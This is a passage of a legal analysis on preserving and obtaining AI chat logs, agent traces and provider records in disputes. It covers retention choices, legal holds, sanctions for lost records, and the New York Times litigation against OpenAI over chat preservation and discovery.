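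A suspension can cause the same problem with less warning. Anthropic may suspend a customer that appears to have broken its rules, and the incident that the customer needs to investigate could itself trigger the suspension. Anthropic accepts no liability for data lost as a result. A deployer should therefore ask to keep its export access during a suspension.

Even a well-drafted clause may be hard to enforce in time, and both companies generally cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of attempted settlement before arbitration, and OpenAI's agreement provides for 60. A log kept for only 30 days would be deleted before either period ended. Anthropic's terms let a customer seek an urgent court order instead, and a deployer could ask for a contract that explicitly exempts requests to preserve records from the waiting period.

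### Choosing where to keep the log

A deployer has to decide which companies should have a readable copy of its prompts and outputs. Many deployers should combine these options.

| Choice | Confidentiality | Cost | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention without a deployer log | Few copies that anyone could leak or demand | Needs approval; may limit access to the newest models | Often no transcript at all |
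| Records at the provider | The provider's staff may see them, and outsiders may demand them | Little extra work | A copy that the deployer cannot edit, but often short-lived and hard for API customers to retrieve |
| Deployer's own log | The deployer controls access, but has to protect a store of sensitive text | Storage, security and staff time | Potentially complete and long-lasting, but an opponent can allege tampering |

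Zero data retention suits a law firm or hospital that does not want an outside company to store its clients' secrets, but the organization may be unable to defend itself if it keeps no log of its own. Suppose a patient alleges that a hospital's AI assistant told her to stop taking a medicine. If nobody kept the conversation, the hospital has only its staff's recollections and perhaps the patient's screenshot. Compliance exports can also be incomplete, because Anthropic's Compliance API omits sessions run on employees' machines under zero data retention.

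Relying on the provider's records takes little effort, but providers lose records too. In November 2025, OpenAI omitted a setting when it reorganized its software, and part of its audit log for API customers stopped recording. Its monitoring missed the problem, which customers reported in February 2026. OpenAI fixed the fault within hours and reconstructed some of the missing entries from other data, but it could not recover who had made each change or from what network address. For some kinds of event, it could restore only the latest change.

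The lost entries concerned API keys, users and projects, not the text of prompts, but they would still matter after a theft. If someone had created a key in December and used it to run an agent, the restored entry could show that the key existed but not who created it. OpenAI advised customers to consider using their own identity and change-management logs as a second source.

A deployer's own log can fill most of the gaps in the providers' exports. It can include the system prompt, the tool definitions and the message numbers that match the provider's records. Companies that use Claude Code or Cowork can start with the stream of events that both products can send to a customer-run server, optionally with prompts and responses, but Anthropic recommends its Compliance API for retrieving conversation content. The log will still lack readable hidden reasoning and classifier scores, which stay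 with the provider.

The main weakness of such a log is that the party with the most to lose often controls it. Tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes detectable, reduces this problem. The log is also a liability, since a hacker can steal it and an opponent can demand it in a lawsuit.

For an agent that can spend money, delete files or advise patients, the deployer's own log is the safest main record. The provider's ordinary retention adds a second copy to check it against, if someone acts within the month. An organization that cannot accept that copy can combine zero data retention with its own encrypted log, though it will find it harder to answer an accusation of tampering. A company that uses a chatbot only to polish internal memos may reasonably decide that the provider's default is enough.

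### What an individual user can request

An individual with a personal account usually has no negotiated contract but may be able to get their records under privacy law. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. The company has one month to respond, as with erasure requests, and can take two more months if the request is complex. California gives its residents a similar right. The person does not have to sue or explain why they want the data.

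According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 1,633,986 access requests from users worldwide in 2024, completed 1,633,452 in whole or in part, and denied 534. It took less than 72 hours on average. OpenAI was still publishing these 2024 figures as its current report in June 2026. They probably reflect a largely automated process, since users can request their data directly in ChatGPT.

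OpenAI counts a partly completed request as completed and does not report how many were partial, so the low number of refusals does not prove that users received everything. A user preparing a legal claim should therefore ask specifically for account data, login times, memories and safety flags as well as chats.

European law gives some support for asking about flags. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a safety score attached to a user's account is probably that user's personal data. The provider could still withhold some details to protect other people's rights or its trade secrets, and it might argue that revealing a score would help people evade its safety checks. Even so, an individual may have a better legal basis for requesting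 these scores than a company with only a standard business contract.

The right covers only the person's own data, so a user cannot obtain someone else's conversations through it. If the user reached the model through an employer or another deployer, Anthropic forwards the request to that business customer. OpenAI does not answer such requests without the customer's written authorization and may redirect the person to the customer. An employee in a dispute over something they typed into a work account will therefore usually have to ask the employer, which may also have the power to delete the chat.

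## Stopping deletion once a dispute is foreseeable

Contracts rarely require a provider to stop deleting records, but US law can, sometimes before anyone has sued. The duty to preserve records falls mainly on the parties to a dispute. Police can also require a provider to keep records by sending a letter, and a judge can order much broader preservation. In 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had asked it to delete, although almost none of those users had any connection to the case.

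### When the duty begins

In US federal courts, a party must preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that the evidence may be relevant to a future one. The federal appeals court in New York set out this test in *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001). The duty can begin without a letter or a court order. Suppose a retailer's AI agent mistakenly cancels orders with a supplier, and the supplier emails to demand compensation. The retailer's duty begins no later than that email, and a court might date it from the day the retailer's engineers worked out what the agent had done. The supplier has the same duty once it seriously considers a claim.

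The duty covers records in a party's possession, custody or control, so the retailer may also have to save what its AI provider stores for it. The provider usually has no such duty while it is a non-party. A private letter asking the provider to keep somebody's chats is worth sending because the provider may agree, but the letter is generally not binding. The supplier should therefore also ask the retailer in writing to use its contractual rights.

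### What a legal hold has to cover

*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a New York ruling that other US courts often follow, requires a party to suspend routine deletion and issue a legal hold once a dispute is foreseeable. For AI records, telling staff not to delete anything achieves little, because software deletes most of them automatically. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, warn that traditional holds miss short-lived and machine-generated data. They advise companies to list all their AI data in advance, including retention settings, and to build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product.

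| Record | How it usually disappears | What the hold should do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' chats | The user deletes them, or the retention period ends | Use the product's hold feature if it has one, and otherwise export them at once |
| API prompts and outputs | The provider's timer runs out, often after 30 days | Save the deployer's own log and send the provider the request numbers |
| Tool traces | The deployer's server overwrites old logs | Stop the overwriting and ask the tool's maker to keep its log |
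| Memory | The agent updates it | Copy it before the agent runs again |
| An agent's working files | The temporary container expires | Download them |
| System prompt and model settings | A programmer changes them | Save the version in use on the day |
| Safety flags | The provider's own schedule ends | Name them in the letter to the provider |

Memory and system prompts are easy to lose because people rarely think of changing them as deletion. An engineer who corrects a faulty system prompt the morning after an incident does the right thing for customers but also destroys evidence, unless someone has saved the old version.

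The duty to preserve does not generally require a company to create records. A deployer that already had zero data retention when the dispute arose can argue that it had nothing to keep. That argument would be much weaker if the deployer switched it on after receiving a demand letter. The closest precedent concerns Google's internal messages, which disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee saved them. In 2023, Judge James Donato in California found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve them, and he later told a jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. An employer that lets staff discuss a disputed matter in temporary AI chats runs a similar risk.

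### Penalties for losing records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when a party to a civil case loses electronic records; state courts have their own rules. The federal judge must find that the party should have preserved the records and lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps. Under the rule makers' official note, those steps need not be perfect, and proportionality is a factor, so a small firm need not spend what a bank would. The note also allows for the failure of a cloud service through no fault of the party, though a court may ask what the party knew about that risk. That allowance would not help a deployer much if it relied on a provider's log knowing that the provider would delete it after 30 days.

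The rule applies only if nobody can restore the lost records or replace them from another source. A deployer that wiped its own log may therefore avoid any penalty by getting the provider's copy in time. Rerunning the prompt is a poor replacement, because a model can answer differently each time and the provider may have changed it since.

If the records are gone and their loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, it might bar a party from using related evidence or let the other side tell the jury about the loss. Harm is hard to prove when nobody can read the missing text. In *Karsch v. Blink Health* (2019), a New York court required only that the surviving evidence plausibly suggest the lost records could have supported the other side's case.

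The harshest measures require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records, and even gross negligence is not enough. With that proof, the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party, tell the jury to do the same, or end the case in the opponent's favour. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the appeals court in New York held that the opponent need only show that intent was more likely than not. A company that forgot about a 30-day deletion timer would probably face the milder measures. A company would find it much harder to deny intent if an administrator had shortened the retention period the day after a demand letter arrived.

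A specific court order makes it easier to punish a party that deletes records, because under Rule 37(b) a judge can penalize disobedience without finding that the party meant to deprive anyone of evidence. Litigants therefore have good reason to ask for a preservation order even when the other side already has a duty to preserve.

### Preservation letters from the government

Police and prosecutors can stop deletion faster under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act. Any federal, state or local government body can ask a communications or storage provider to preserve records it already has, and the provider must take all necessary steps to do so. The request does not require a judge's approval or probable cause. Police still need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get the records.

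The provider has to keep the records for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. The statute doesn't clearly provide for a third period. Providers typically copy the account, so a chat the user deletes later remains in the saved copy. Under Justice Department guidance, investigators should not use preservation letters for records that do not exist yet, so they need another letter to cover what a running agent does after the first one. A letter that arrives on day 31 is too late for an API log that the provider deleted on day 30.

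The user often does not know about the letter. Some lawyers think the practice is unconstitutional. Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that copying an account's contents at the government's request is a seizure and ordinarily requires probable cause, or at least reasonable suspicion. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), partly because the user could still reach his account and the government could not read the copy without further legal process. Private litigants cannot use section 2703(f). EU authorities have a comparable tool, the European Preservation Order.

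### The order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The newspaper alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduced its articles for users, which made users' conversations central evidence. On 23 January 2024, it wrote to remind OpenAI of its duty to preserve the models' output. OpenAI replied on 29 February that keeping every input and output indefinitely would be disproportionate and not feasible, and it continued deleting chats under its normal policy.

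OpenAI says The Times then did not object for ten months. However, the News Plaintiffs (2026), the newspapers and other publishers filing jointly in the case, list an email from The Times to OpenAI on 5 March 2024 among the letters about preservation. The Times may therefore not have been silent, but it did not ask the court to intervene until January 2025. A litigant who receives a refusal like OpenAI's would do better to go to court within weeks.

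Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. She still had no clear answer in May, when the publishers sent her figures suggesting that the deletions were large. On 13 May 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

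The next day, OpenAI (2025) sent Wang a letter asking her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organizations. She refused on 16 May. In her second *Order* (2025), she returned to an example from January of a user who uses ChatGPT to get around The Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If many users did this, the surviving chats would make copying look rarer than it was. She left open whether the burden was proportionate and invited the parties to suggest narrower arrangements.

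At a hearing on 27 May, Wang told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also limited the order to the data OpenAI was already preserving, which was text from the API and from ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro. In a public notice in June, OpenAI said the order also covered the Team plan for small businesses, but did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

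OpenAI (2025) filed an objection to Wang's order with the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 3 June. It argued that a court needs a substantial basis for believing that preservation would be useful, and that the publishers had only speculated that users were deleting conversations to cover their tracks. OpenAI said it already kept tens of billions of consumer conversations that the parties could sample. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users, who confided family problems and business secrets to ChatGPT. The publishers had accused OpenAI of destroying data in response to events in the lawsuit, and OpenAI complained that Wang ruled the next day, before it could deny the accusation.

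OpenAI had a good point that the theory about users deleting logs to hide what they had done did not apply to API customers. They could not pick out individual logs for deletion, because everything stored under the standard policy expired after 30 days. But this expiry also meant that there were no older API logs to sample, whereas billions of undeleted ChatGPT conversations remained. Wang kept the API within the order.

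In response to the suggestion that they test ChatGPT themselves, the publishers argued that OpenAI had added blocks and filters after they sued, making it harder to get their articles out of the system, MediaPost reported. If so, a test in 2025 could not show what users had received in 2023.

Stein upheld the order on 26 June 2025. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein could uphold it even if he would not have issued it himself.

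Users had almost no say in the order. One user tried to join the case, but Wang rejected the attempt on procedural grounds. Another user, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order amounted to a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected that description in June, pointing out that she had told a private company to keep data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit.

OpenAI's ongoing preservation duty ended by agreement, with effect from 26 September 2025. Wang approved the News Plaintiffs and OpenAI's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI also had to keep preserving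 the output of certain agreed accounts.

The order may still matter to people in unrelated disputes. OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so a chat that an American consumer deleted between mid-April and late August 2025 may still exist on its servers. This assumes OpenAI complied with the order, which the publishers now dispute.

### The sanctions motion of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing that it could search them. They allege that after The Times sued, OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. They also allege that it compressed tens of billions of other chats on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable.

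The claim about compression is weaker than the claim about deletion. Compressed logs still exist, and OpenAI later decompressed 20 million of them for a sample Wang ordered it to hand over. Under Rule 37(e), a record is not lost if someone can restore it, although restoring billions of them might cost more than a court would make a party spend.

The most serious allegation is that OpenAI disobeyed the May 2025 order. The publishers had chosen the sample's 20 million chats from a list, but OpenAI replaced more than a million of them before producing the sample because the originals were gone. It replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. Those 731,402 chats are under 4 percent of the sample, but the publishers put the total replaced at 10 percent, or over two million chats.

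The publishers also contend that an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, admitted that the company considered how to comply and then took no steps. OpenAI had told Stein in June 2025 that it was preserving text prompts and outputs from consumer ChatGPT and the API. The two accounts can hardly both be right, but most of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion. The publishers say the deletions happened while the order was in force. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it produced the sample that December. Any deletions in October would not have breached the order, although OpenAI arguably still had to keep chats that the publishers had already selected.

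The allegation about search tools concerns Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort to measure and block the repetition of copyrighted text. According to the publishers, the project had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023, with identifying details removed, and OpenAI had tools to search them. A second set contained 10 million. But Monaco swore in May 2025 that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that even a trial version would need dedicated engineering time. The publishers learned about the tools in April 2026, when the court made him testify a second time.

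OpenAI can distinguish searching 78 million prepared chats from searching tens of billions of compressed ones. OpenAI (2025) explained in an earlier brief that it compresses old logs and stores them offline, where only limited details such as the date remain searchable. But the publishers had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs before it deleted or compressed them. They say that OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, and that it searched those tables when Wang ordered a test in 2025. If that is accurate, the difficulty of searching compressed logs does not explain why OpenAI could not have done the monthly searches.

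The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. They also want a finding that its logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and repetition of their articles, a ban on OpenAI arguing otherwise, an instruction to the jury and their legal costs. Barring OpenAI from relying on the chats looks easiest to justify, because it matches the damage and Rule 37(b) does not require proof of intent. The finding about what the logs would have shown goes much further. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million other logs, and a court may prefer to let the parties argue from those.

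OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused The Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In its formal response in mid-August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also argued that they had mischaracterized events and attacked routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

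Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March. After the July motion, she told the parties to propose a timetable for written arguments by 17 July (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

### How much a court should make a provider keep

The best argument for broad preservation is that a judge can later allow data to be deleted but cannot restore them afterward. Keeping a chat is also less intrusive than disclosing it to the opposing party. But millions of people had asked OpenAI to delete their chats, and a store of deleted conversations attracts hackers and further legal demands. The publishers estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant, which is still 10,000 to 60,000 per billion.

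Deleted chats are needed only if they differ from the surviving ones. Suppose users delete one chat in ten, and copied articles appear ten times as often in deleted chats as in surviving ones. The true rate of copying would then be 1.9 times the rate in surviving chats (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), so a sample of surviving chats would understate it by almost half.

A court can test Wang's worry with a sample of deleted chats. By the publishers' estimate, a million ordinary chats would include between 10 and 60 containing the publishers' content. If a million deleted chats included several hundred, her worry would have strong support. At the hearing on 27 May 2025, she endorsed a similar comparison that OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI carried it out, but the result is hidden in the public version of the sanctions motion. The broad order was reasonable as an emergency measure while nobody knew the answer,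 but it is harder to defend for the four months it remained in force after a test was available.

Other designs keep less data or limit who can see it. A provider can search logs before deleting them and save only the matches, as the publishers wanted OpenAI to do. This protects most users, but the search might miss a paraphrased article. Segregated storage keeps everything but separates it from the provider's ordinary systems. OpenAI told users in June 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could reach the preserved chats. Removing names also protects users, but heavy redaction can ruin the evidence. Wang called OpenAI's first redacted version of the 20 million chats "unusable".

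Maatman and colleagues recommend offering the court limits by date, region or group of users, backed by figures on cost and privacy. They see the October 2025 agreement as a model for ending a broad order. Most disputes about an AI agent can start with a much narrower request, because they concern one deployer and a few days of activity. If a letter gives the account, the dates and the request numbers, the provider need only set aside a few files and cannot easily object that this would expose millions of strangers.

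## Getting records from a party to a civil lawsuit

A party to a US federal civil case can get records from the other side by sending a written request under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 26 limits which records the party can request. A judge does not have to approve the request in advance and usually becomes involved only if the two sides cannot agree on the response.

### How a request works

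Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of anything that is not privileged, is relevant to a party's claim or defence, and is proportional to the needs of the case. If a retailer's AI purchasing agent orders ten times the intended quantity and the supplier sues for the price, the retailer might plead that the order was an obvious mistake. The agent's prompts, tool trace and system prompt would be relevant to that defence, but staff chats with the same model about holiday schedules would not.

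Proportionality depends on six factors in the rule: the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the records would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor often favours the party requesting AI records, because only the other side can see the logs. In a dispute over a $40,000 order, a court would readily make the retailer produce three days of one agent's logs, but would be much less likely to make it restore two years of archived traffic. Rule 26(b)(2)(B) also lets a party hold back data that would cost too much to retrieve, but the party must identify the source, and a judge can still order production for good cause.

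A Rule 34 request must describe the records with reasonable particularity. For an agent session, it should give the account, dates and any known request numbers. It should ask separately for the system prompt, tool trace, memory and model version, because a request for "all chats" may not cover them. It should also specify a format. Otherwise, the other side may choose any reasonably usable form, which may lack the timestamps and identifiers needed to match one log with another.

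The other side has 30 days to respond. It must explain each objection specifically and say whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. If the response is inadequate, the requesting party must try to resolve the dispute with the other side before asking the judge to compel production under Rule 37. The 30 days normally start only after the parties have met to plan discovery, so an API log set to be deleted after 30 days will be gone before the first response is due unless someone has stopped the deletion.

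### Records that the provider stores

The "possession, custody or control" test comes from Rule 34, and *Flagg v. City of Detroit* applied it to messages held by a service provider. The plaintiff sued on behalf of a boy whose mother, Tamara Greene, was killed in 2003, and alleged that Detroit officials had obstructed the murder investigation. The officials had used text-messaging devices from SkyTel. Detroit dropped the service in 2004, but SkyTel still had copies of at least some messages four years later.

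The plaintiff subpoenaed SkyTel for the messages of 34 people. Detroit objected that the Stored Communications Act barred SkyTel from disclosing their content in a civil case without consent, which the city refused to give. Judge Gerald Rosen reasoned in *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants’ Motions to Preclude Discovery of Electronic Communications* (2008) that if Detroit could block disclosure by withholding consent, it could also permit disclosure by consenting. That power amounted to a legal right to obtain the messages, and Detroit had to use it. Otherwise, a party could keep information from discovery through the "simple expedient of storing it with a third party".

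Detroit gave Rosen only purchase orders and incomplete, unsigned forms instead of its full contract. He assumed the contract gave the city some right of access, because the city was unlikely to have paid for an archive it could not read. A court may assume the same about a deployer that fails to produce its contract with an AI provider.

Judge Rosen told the plaintiff to send a Rule 34 request to the city instead. The city would forward it to SkyTel, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Flagg v. Detroit, City of et al* (2009). Two magistrate judges would then read the messages privately and decide which ones the plaintiff could have, so he would not see the officials' personal messages. Rosen avoided deciding whether the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to answer civil subpoenas, as the title of eDiscovery Law's *Avoiding Question of Whether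 Third-Party’s Compliance with Subpoena Might Violate Stored Communications* (2008) indicates. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) nevertheless cites *Flagg* as holding that it does.

The same reasoning applies to AI chats. As Colorado Lawyer argues, anyone who can log in and export a chat history has control of it. The same is true of a deployer with a compliance export. If the export fails, a court can order the party to authorize the provider to release the records, as a Kansas court did with a litigant's email in *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012).

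Control can also come from a law instead of a contract. Rosen cited a 1972 case in which an aircraft company had to obtain transcripts of its employees' testimony because a government rule entitled each employee to a copy. A court could plausibly apply similar reasoning to a user with a right of access under the GDPR or California law, even for records that the app does not export, such as login times, but this extension is untested.

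Courts disagree about what counts as control of a record. Many require a legal right to the record, while some, including federal courts in New York, also accept a practical ability to get it. Suppose a small deployer has no contractual right to its old logs, but the provider's support staff would send them if asked. The deployer might have to ask for them in a New York case but not in a Michigan one. Under either test, the other side would usually have to seek safety scores and hidden reasoning from the provider.

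Companies also commonly miss records in employees' personal accounts. In *Riddell Sports v. Brooks* (1994), a company had to produce tapes that one of its officers had made of his telephone calls, because he had recorded them as part of his job. A sales manager who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a disputed contract similarly creates records as part of the job. The employer should ask about such accounts before telling a court that it has produced everything.

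### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

When the provider is a party, it cannot deny that it controls the records on its own servers, so the dispute is usually over how many it must produce. The largest example is the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which the news publishers asked in May 2024 for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its compressed archive of tens of billions of conversations. The two sides agreed to use a sample but took more than a year to settle its size.

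The last column applies the publishers' estimate of relevance, 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations.

| Date | Proposal | Conversations | Expected relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Publishers | More than 1.4 billion | At least 14,000 to 84,000 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Up to 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |
| July 2025 | Publishers | 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |
| By August 2025 | Agreed | 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |

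OpenAI had based its sampling proposals on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size. In a random sample of *n* conversations, the margin of error for a share *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the 95 percent confidence level. If the true share is 0.001 percent, a sample of 20 million conversations would estimate it to within about 14 percent of its value, and a sample of 120 million to within about 6 percent. Either is good enough for an overall rate. But a small publisher whose articles accounted for one in a hundred of the relevant conversations could expect only about 2 of them in the smaller sample and 12 in the larger. The publishers accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more.

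The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business (formerly Team), and the API. It could still include work conversations that employees had on personal accounts.

In October 2025, the two sides discovered that they understood their agreement differently. The publishers expected to receive all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI said it had offered only a set to search. It proposed to look for the publishers' works using search terms and n-gram matching, which finds runs of identical words in two texts, and to produce only the matching conversations. For the rest, it would supply data from classifiers, which are programs that label what a conversation is about without showing the text.

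On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, whatever the parties had agreed earlier. She found that OpenAI had not explained why users would not be protected enough by the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order, which restricts who can see and use evidence in the case. She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers received an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so nobody had argued about its users' privacy. The passage Wang quoted does refer to "Anthropic's proposed compromise", which makes the case a weak precedent for compelling production.

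In a ruling dated 2 December, Wang refused to reconsider and gave fuller reasons. She found that conversations reproducing the publishers' articles were relevant to their claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. She called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected them adequately. Two days later, she told OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors who were suing it in a proposed class action.

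District Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026 under the same lenient standard as the preservation order. He found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

### Did the publishers need every conversation?

OpenAI had a strong privacy argument. The publishers themselves estimated that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with their articles. OpenAI (2025) argued in its main brief that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers still leaves much private material, such as medical details, source code and trading strategies. People may also be identifiable after their names are removed. In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

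OpenAI also pointed out that the users had no chance to object. It relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the federal appeals court in New York overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls because the judge had not limited the order to relevant calls. The court also found that a protective order was not enough, because it did not prevent the initial disclosure. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a magistrate judge in the same district as Wang had made plaintiffs use search terms to find relevant chats with a weight-loss service.

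Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that Stein distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret recordings that might have been illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. This difference is real but limited. A person who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen to tell OpenAI but hasn't chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers, so the justification for that second disclosure has to rest mainly on the protective order and the removal of names.

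*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Stein also held that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's. OpenAI had cited Rule 26(b)(2)(C)(i), which requires a court to limit discovery that a party can obtain in a less burdensome way. But the rule refers to information available from "some other source", and only OpenAI had these conversations. OpenAI had a stronger argument under the general proportionality test, which lets a judge consider a narrower method without requiring the judge to adopt it.

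The publishers had good reason not to let OpenAI do the searching. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that the party that controls the search tools and decides what counts as a match also controls what the other side can check. N-gram matching finds copied sentences well, but it can miss a close paraphrase or a summary that users could read instead of the article. Such summaries matter because fair use depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers replace the originals in the market.

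The full sample of 20 million conversations was needed because conversations that drew on the publishers' work were rare. A random sample of 100,000 would probably contain between one and six of them, too few to test how many OpenAI's search had missed. Fair use alone did not require 20 million, because a sample of 100,000 would show what share of ChatGPT use concerns news to within about 0.3 percentage points.

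The court could have let the publishers' experts run their own searches on OpenAI's computers and take away only the relevant conversations, plus a small random sample. This would have protected users better without leaving OpenAI in charge of the search. The parties already used a similar arrangement for OpenAI's training data, which the plaintiffs inspected on laptops in one room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs complained that it took dozens of emails and calls and repeated flights across the country, so they had little reason to want another one. Secure remote access would have removed the need for the flights.

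In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million anonymous, recently discovered logs in addition to the original sample of 20 million conversations, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law, so they may show copying that later conversations would not. Wang left the privacy terms to a confidential settlement conference. The publishers have since asked for sanctions over the original sample, and in early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

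Most litigants are unlikely to receive strangers' chats on this scale. Wang allowed it largely because OpenAI's defence depended on how people use ChatGPT in general. A provider sued over dangerous medical advice may likewise have to produce other users' conversations if it argues that its model almost never gives such advice. If it argues only that this user ignored a warning, the user's own chats may be enough.

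In *Slam Corp. v. Lynk Global* (2025), Delaware's Court of Chancery warned that putting confidential discovery material into an open AI tool counts as disclosing it to a third party. A lawyer who pastes an opponent's chat logs into a public chatbot for a summary could therefore breach a protective order.

### What a party can withhold

A party can withhold relevant chats if they are privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that a party or its representative prepares for litigation. An opponent can sometimes get work product by showing a substantial need for it, but courts protect a lawyer's mental impressions more strongly. A party that withholds a document on either ground must normally list it and describe it well enough for the other side to challenge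 the claim.

A party may not have to hand over every prompt its lawyers used to test a model. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books, and their complaint included answers their lawyers had obtained from it. OpenAI asked for all the lawyers' prompts and outputs, including the unsuccessful ones. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce them, but the district judge reversed that ruling in August 2024 because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to produce only the prompts and outputs behind the examples in their complaint. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the court reached the same result in May 2025, when Anthropic asked for the music publishers' tests.

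This rule protects lawyers' strategy but also lets them choose which test results to reveal. If a complaint shows ten copied passages, it matters a great deal whether the lawyers needed 20 attempts or 20,000 to get them. The defendant can run its own tests, but the model may have changed since the plaintiff's tests. The defendant is more likely to see the failed attempts if the plaintiff calls an expert to testify about the tests, because Rule 26(a)(2) generally requires an expert's report to disclose the facts and data the expert considered.

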